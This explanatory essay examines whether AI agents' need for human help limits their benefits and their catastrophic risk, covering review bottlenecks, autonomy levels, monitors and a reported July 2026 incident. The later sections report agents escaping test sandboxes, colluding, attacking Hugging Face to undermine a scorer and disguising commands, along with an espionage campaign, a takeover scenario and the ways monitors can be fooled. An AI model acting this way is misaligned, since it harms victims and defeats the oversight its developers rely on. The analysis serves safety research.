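Faster coding helps a company's customers only if the code reaches them. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

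Demirer and colleagues found that developers who had adopted everything from autocomplete to agents that work unattended recorded 180% more commits (small saved changes to code). But these developers worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, the finished versions that people can install. The researchers also examined four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had grown in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't grown in any.

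They explain this by the human work that remains between writing code and releasing it, such as review. Their model combines the output of one stage, X, with the human effort at the next stage, H. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more of one can hardly replace the other. In a simplified version with a single stage and equal weights, output is:

Y = (½X^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3)

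If the amount of code (X) and human effort (H) both start at 1, so does output (Y). Multiplying code by 2.8 without adding human effort raises output by only 24%, and even unlimited code would raise it by at most 26%. Doubling both code and human effort would double output, so a company that buys agents without adding review capacity will see little of the benefit.

Review may not be the whole explanation. Developers may be putting more into each release, in which case counting releases understates their output. Some of the extra code may be for projects that nobody meant to publish. Finding users may be another obstacle, even for new apps that reach the app stores. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps are poor or people need time to discover them.

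### In the loop, on the loop, or as a fallback

Companies organise human involvement in several ways. One is to keep a person in the loop, so that the agent cannot proceed past certain points until someone responds, as when Claude Code waited for permission. This limits the agent to the reviewer's speed. Another is to put a person on the loop, who monitors the agent as it works and can stop it. Experienced users of Claude Code tend to supervise it this way, but it works only if the person notices a problem before the damage is done.

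A person can also take over jobs the agent can't finish. In September 2026, Meta tested this with Muse, a personal assistant that can phone businesses to book a haircut or ask whether an item is in stock. According to The Business Times' *Meta testing a ‘human concierge’ for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, the company had human contractors make some of the calls for half of its employees. One employee had complained that his insurance company kept hanging up when it heard an AI. A Meta vice-president wrote that tests with human callers had reached success rates of 95 to 98%, higher than with AI calls, but she didn't give the AI's rate.

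Employees objected that contractors might see private information, and one found a racist remark in the transcript of a contractor's call. The vice-president admitted Meta should have disclosed the arrangement properly and said it had withdrawn the feature for now. The insurance company's refusal still left a person to make the call, even though Muse's reasoning hadn't failed. A better model wouldn't necessarily have fixed this.

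Google told the New York Times in 2019 that people started about a quarter of the calls made by its phone-booking system, Duplex, and had to step in on 15% of the rest, according to Shivam in *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous*. People therefore took part in about 36% of the calls. Perplexity acknowledged that people occasionally supported its shopping agent but didn't say how often. OpenAI's Operator, which used a web browser, instead handed control back to the user when it got stuck.

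When the company supplies the fallback, its customers can't tell how much the agent did alone. Someone who saw only completed haircut bookings would overestimate what Muse can do by itself. Handing control back to the user makes the failure visible, but the user, like Bainbridge's operators, then has to work out what the system has already done, often after she has stopped paying attention.

### Moving a task up the scale

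Feng, McDonald and Zhang proposed five levels of autonomy, which the owner can use to hand over a task gradually. The table applies these levels to the shop's refunds, with evidence that might justify moving to the next level.

| User's role | How the shop handles refunds | Evidence for moving up |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The owner decides each refund and tells the agent which form to fill in | The forms are correct |
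| 2. Collaborator | She and the agent share the work, and she edits its drafts | She rarely changes a draft |
| 3. Consultant | The agent handles each case and asks for her views on unclear ones | It asks about the cases she would have wanted to discuss |
| 4. Approver | The agent does everything except pay, which needs her permission | Careful checks find almost no wrong refunds |
| 5. Observer | The agent pays, while she checks a sample and can stop it | – |

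Suppose the agent has reached level 4, and the owner has approved 300 refunds without finding a mistake. If she examined each one properly, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are wrong. With a limit of 100 euros per refund, mistakes would cost her at most about one euro per refund on average. If each review takes two minutes and her time is worth 30 euros an hour, each review also costs her one euro. She would lose little by moving refunds within the limit to level 5.

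But 300 approvals are good evidence that the agent is reliable only if she checked them carefully. Suppose 3% of the refunds were wrong and she caught errors as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, 13.6% of the time. She would then have a 29% chance of seeing no mistakes in 300 refunds and promoting the agent despite its errors. If she had caught every error, that chance would have been about one in 9,000.

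The reviewer can test her own attention by having an employee slip ten deliberately wrong refunds into the queue. If she approves eight of them, her clean record means little. Instead of glancing at every refund, she could pick 30 a month at random and compare each with the customer's messages and the bank statement. This takes less time and gives her a more reliable estimate of how often refunds are wrong, although she would need several months of samples to detect rare errors.

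The agent can work at a different level for each task. It can pay small refunds at level 5, ask permission for larger ones at level 4, and still need the owner's help with the board report at level 2. A task may also have to move back down. If the shop changes its refund policy or the agent gets a new model, the earlier record comes from a different system, and the owner should go back to approving each payment until she has a new record.

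## What the limit means for catastrophic-risk scenarios

If an agent can't finish a checkout without someone correcting it, it presumably can't carry out a takeover either. People who worry about catastrophes, such as attacks that disable a country's essential services or AI systems that escape human control, therefore have reason to hope that agents keep needing help, even though the owner of the web shop wants an agent that needs less.

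### The reassuring argument

This reassurance rests on two premises:

1. A catastrophe caused by autonomous AI requires a long chain of correct actions.
2. Current agents break such chains unless people help them.

If causing a catastrophe takes a long chain of steps, and AI agents can't complete such a chain without human help, then autonomous AI can't cause a catastrophe yet. The simple formula for error accumulation seems to support this, since it gives an agent with 99% accuracy per step almost no chance of completing 1,000 steps. The argument covers only current agents, so it isn't refuted by growth in the length of tasks they can complete. But it assumes that nobody would willingly give an agent the help it needs, and that the danger ends once the agent fails at a step.

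### When the attackers do the steering

Someone who wants to cause harm can steer an agent just as the shop owner does. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case from September of that year. A group that Anthropic believes is sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

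Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself. People chose the targets and made a few critical decisions, such as whether to go from exploring a target to attacking it and which stolen data to keep. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. On Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scale of autonomy, these people were approvers, one level below observers.

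While working for the attackers, Claude made the kinds of mistakes that honest users complain about. It often overstated its findings, claimed to have passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but they still got into some of their targets.

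An unreliable agent can even be more useful to an attacker than to the shop owner. Suppose a break-in would take an expert ten hours, and checking whether the agent got in takes ten minutes. Delegating the job saves time if the agent succeeds in more than 1.7% of attempts (ten minutes divided by ten hours). The shop owner must also allow for damage from errors she misses, but an attacker doesn't suffer the damage his agent does to other people.

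Anthropic is the only source for the figures on this campaign, and it inferred Claude's share of the work from the pace and volume of requests. The group was also well funded, and spying on 30 organisations is far from a catastrophe. But the case shows why an AI's need for human help offers limited protection, since the people helping may want to do harm.

### One success in twenty attempts

An agent that fails nine times out of ten is useless for paying refunds. For an attacker who needs to get in only once, it may be good enough. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is:

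1 − 0.9^20 = 88%

This is pass@k again, with k equal to 20. An attacker can usually tell which attempt worked, because he finds out whether he has gained access.

The attempts may not be independent, since agents tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. Suppose the 10% is an average across targets, where attacks always succeed on one in ten and always fail on the rest. Attacking one randomly chosen target 20 times then still has only a 10% chance of success. Attacking 20 different targets once each has an 88% chance of at least one success, if each target independently has a one-in-ten chance of being vulnerable. Clustered failures therefore make repeated attacks on a particular bank less likely to succeed, but they don't protect banks in general from an attacker who would accept any of them.

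Failed attempts can also alert the defenders. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and q the chance that a failed one leads the defenders to stop the whole campaign. With up to k attempts:

P(at least one success) = p(1 − r^k) / (1 − r), where r = (1 − p)(1 − q)

The table uses a 10% chance of success per attempt and a maximum of 20 attempts.

| Chance that a failed attempt ends the campaign | Chance of at least one success |
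|---|---|
| 0% | 88% |
| 10% | 52% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 100% | 10% |

Repetition helps most when failed attempts have few consequences and go unnoticed. That may be true of attacks on poorly defended companies. If an AI system openly tried to take control of its developer's computers and failed, it would be unlikely to get another 19 attempts.

### Long chains that agents have completed

The claim that agents fail partway through long chains of steps is also too general. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, built a simulated 32-stage attack on a company's network, from first exploration to full control. It estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 stages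 on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

According to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished one simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos version also finished a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had got stuck partway through.

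If all 32 stages were equally hard and any failure ended the attempt, a model would need a success rate of 96.3% per stage to finish 3 attempts in 10, and 98.4% to finish 6. A gain of about two percentage points per stage would double the number of complete attacks. But with only ten attempts per version, the improvement from 3 to 6 could be due to chance.

Mythos Preview completed a separate set of six self-contained security tasks on every attempt, even though the AI Security Institute gave it a fortieth of the text budget it allowed for the simulated attacks. Each task would take an expert an estimated eight hours or more. An agent's record on board reports is therefore poor evidence of what it can do in computer security. One likely reason for the difference is that an agent trying to break into a system usually learns at once whether an action worked.

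METR found a similar division when it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, such as finding security flaws, when progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent's moves. A lone attack on a careless company may require little of these abilities, but a takeover would require much more.

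The simulated networks were also easier targets than many real ones because they were small and had no active defenders. The agent started with access to the network and instructions to attack, and it was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms, as in the first row of the table above. The AI Security Institute concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it has access, but the institute can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

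### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents completed a long chain of actions against a real company. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models, with fewer safeguards than its public products have, could exploit security flaws. The agents escaped their isolated test environments and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

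METR's independent review found that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The model mainly responsible was an internal one, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI never intended to release.

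In its official account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot" and concludes that without proper safeguards, capable agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI judged alignment (how well a model's behaviour fits its developers' intentions) to have failed as much as security had.

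People had given the agents hacking problems, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra, who took part in the investigation, explains that most of the attackers were trying to learn more about the test's automatic scorer so they could find better ways to undermine it. They could already work out the expected answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had found them.

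The agents' failures on their assigned work made the situation more dangerous. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, and 93% of the problems that the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. The agents rarely gave up, even when a problem seemed impossible, and OpenAI found that some took greater risks the longer they reasoned. These agents failed at their tasks and then did something worse, which contradicts the reassuring assumption that an agent that fails is no longer a threat.

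The agents also did harm while mistaken about what they were doing. Their attack didn't improve their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how they had found their answers. Some agents also disrupted one another's work. Hugging Face still had intruders in its systems. An agent can therefore cause damage with a plan that makes no sense, even though it may need a long chain of correct actions to finish a useful job.

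The circumstances were unusual, however. The agents had reduced safeguards, and those that drove the attack used an extraordinary amount of reasoning. OpenAI says that by pooling their work, they achieved far more than any one could have alone. A single agent on a modest budget wouldn't necessarily do anything similar. But companies now routinely run many agents at once, as Sumner did with 64 copies of Claude when he ported Bun. The damage was limited. The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face, but OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data or its products.

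### Breaking in and staying in

An intruder needs to succeed only once, but an AI system operating independently of its developers would have to avoid shutdown on every day it runs. If investigators had a 2% chance of finding and stopping it on any given day, it would have a 55% chance of lasting 30 days and a 2.6% chance of lasting 180 days. This calculation has the same form as pass^k, with each day as another trial the system must pass.

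Running many copies would help only if finding one didn't lead investigators to the others. With 100 independent copies, the chance that at least one lasts 180 days is about 93%. The real figure would be lower, because investigators who found one copy would look for others. The daily risk could fall over time if the system managed to interfere with the tools people use to find it.

Evidence about these abilities is more reassuring than evidence about single attacks. In *RepliBench* (2025), Black, Stickland and colleagues at the AI Security Institute tested five models on the skills an AI system would need to copy itself and keep running without human help. These include obtaining money and computing power and staying active for long periods. The models could do many of the separate tasks but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up lasting copies. The researchers concluded that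 none posed a credible threat of self-replication at the time. Newer models have since far surpassed the best of the five, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

In early 2026, METR studied whether more recent models could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a very small one. They couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company had prioritized shutting it down. Agents often deceived people or exceeded their instructions to complete hard tasks, but METR knew of none that had taken extreme actions to gain lasting power outside artificial scenarios.

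METR, which published these findings in May, also expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. The attack on Hugging Face happened two months after publication. In August, Cotra wrote that leading agents would probably be able to maintain a hidden deployment inside an AI company within six months. She describes how this could lead to a takeover. The agents would weaken the company's monitoring and draw newer, more capable models into the group. As the company handed more of its work to these models, the group could gradually take control of the company's AI development. By then, governments and armed forces might depend on the same systems.

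Cotra's forecast is a personal judgment, which she expressly separates from the views of METR and the other investigators. Each stage of her scenario would also have to go undetected long enough to make the next one possible. But she points out the agents in July weren't trying very hard to hide from people, so catching them doesn't show how well agents could hide if they tried harder.

The reassuring argument is therefore strongest for scenarios in which an AI system would have to survive for months while people tried to stop it, and weakest for single attacks on poorly defended targets, especially if a person is willing to help.

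### Supervision that disappears as agents improve

People who correct an agent's mistakes also see what it is doing. Sumner, for instance, caught the empty placeholders in the port of Bun because he was reading the agents' output. This oversight is a by-product of the agent's need for help, so it shrinks as the agent gets better.

Suppose the shop owner examines a job only when it fails. Her agent does 1,000 jobs a year and fails at half of them. In ten of the 1,000, it also does something harmful that doesn't affect the result, such as copying customers' addresses to an outside service. If this is equally common in failed and successful jobs, she will find about five of the ten cases. A better agent fails at only 5% of jobs, so she gives it 10,000 a year. If its harmful behaviour is just as common as before, she will find about five of the 100 cases. She may conclude that nothing has changed,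 because she finds as many cases as before, but the number she misses has risen from about 5 to about 95.

Something similar has already happened in code review. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold as AI raised output. Asking people to approve every action doesn't replace the lost attention, because of approval fatigue.

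The agents that attacked Hugging Face first drew the attention of OpenAI's security team on 4 July, a week before the break-in, when their constant activity crashed an internal service. The team investigated, closed some of the routes the agents had used, and rebuilt the service, after which the tests resumed. If the agents had put less strain on the service, the team might not have investigated.

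OpenAI saw the disruption, but nobody understood what it meant. Another team at the company had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled the July crash didn't know how significant this was. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A security alert led OpenAI to the agents on 19 July, eight days after they first got into Hugging Face's systems and three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

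The need for human help is a weak basis for a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Such a case would depend on a weakness that the developer is trying to remove, because customers pay for agents that need less help. It could also go out of date without anyone noticing. The AI Security Institute's results for Mythos Preview changed considerably between two versions of the same model, with no new product launch to prompt a new assessment.

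A safety case can instead rely on controls that should still work if the agent is competent, such as automatic monitoring. To test such monitoring, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately. Current models have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so METR concluded that fooling the monitors would be very hard for them.

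This protection has limits too. In about 7% of the records METR and its partners examined after the July attack, agents had disguised one command as another. These attempts were small and fairly obvious, and the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer. Cotra warns that the same techniques would affect the records people read, and that the investigators might have missed more extensive fakes.

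### Autonomy in risk thresholds

AI developers generally don't wait for full autonomy before they treat a model as dangerous. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model reaches the High level in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, even if the novice has to do all the physical work. It reaches the High level in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks. The Critical level in cybersecurity includes models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention.

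Under these definitions, a model that needs regular human help can still be at the High level. Its need for help is mainly evidence about whether it has reached the Critical level. This is a sensible use of evidence about autonomy, because it helps distinguish degrees of danger without implying that a model that needs help is safe.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which a large group of independent experts wrote before the Hugging Face attack, treats unreliability as a danger in itself. According to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards*, current systems fail unpredictably, and no combination of existing methods prevents every failure. Agents make this worse because people have less opportunity to step in before a failure does harm. An unreliable agent that couldn't carry out a takeover could still injure patients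 by mishandling a hospital's medication orders.

The experts deal separately with loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. This would require abilities such as evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans. According to a summary in AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a full loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. They also warned that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A model that behaves differently in a test could hide a dangerous ability, so its failure to complete a long task would be weaker evidence that it can't complete one.
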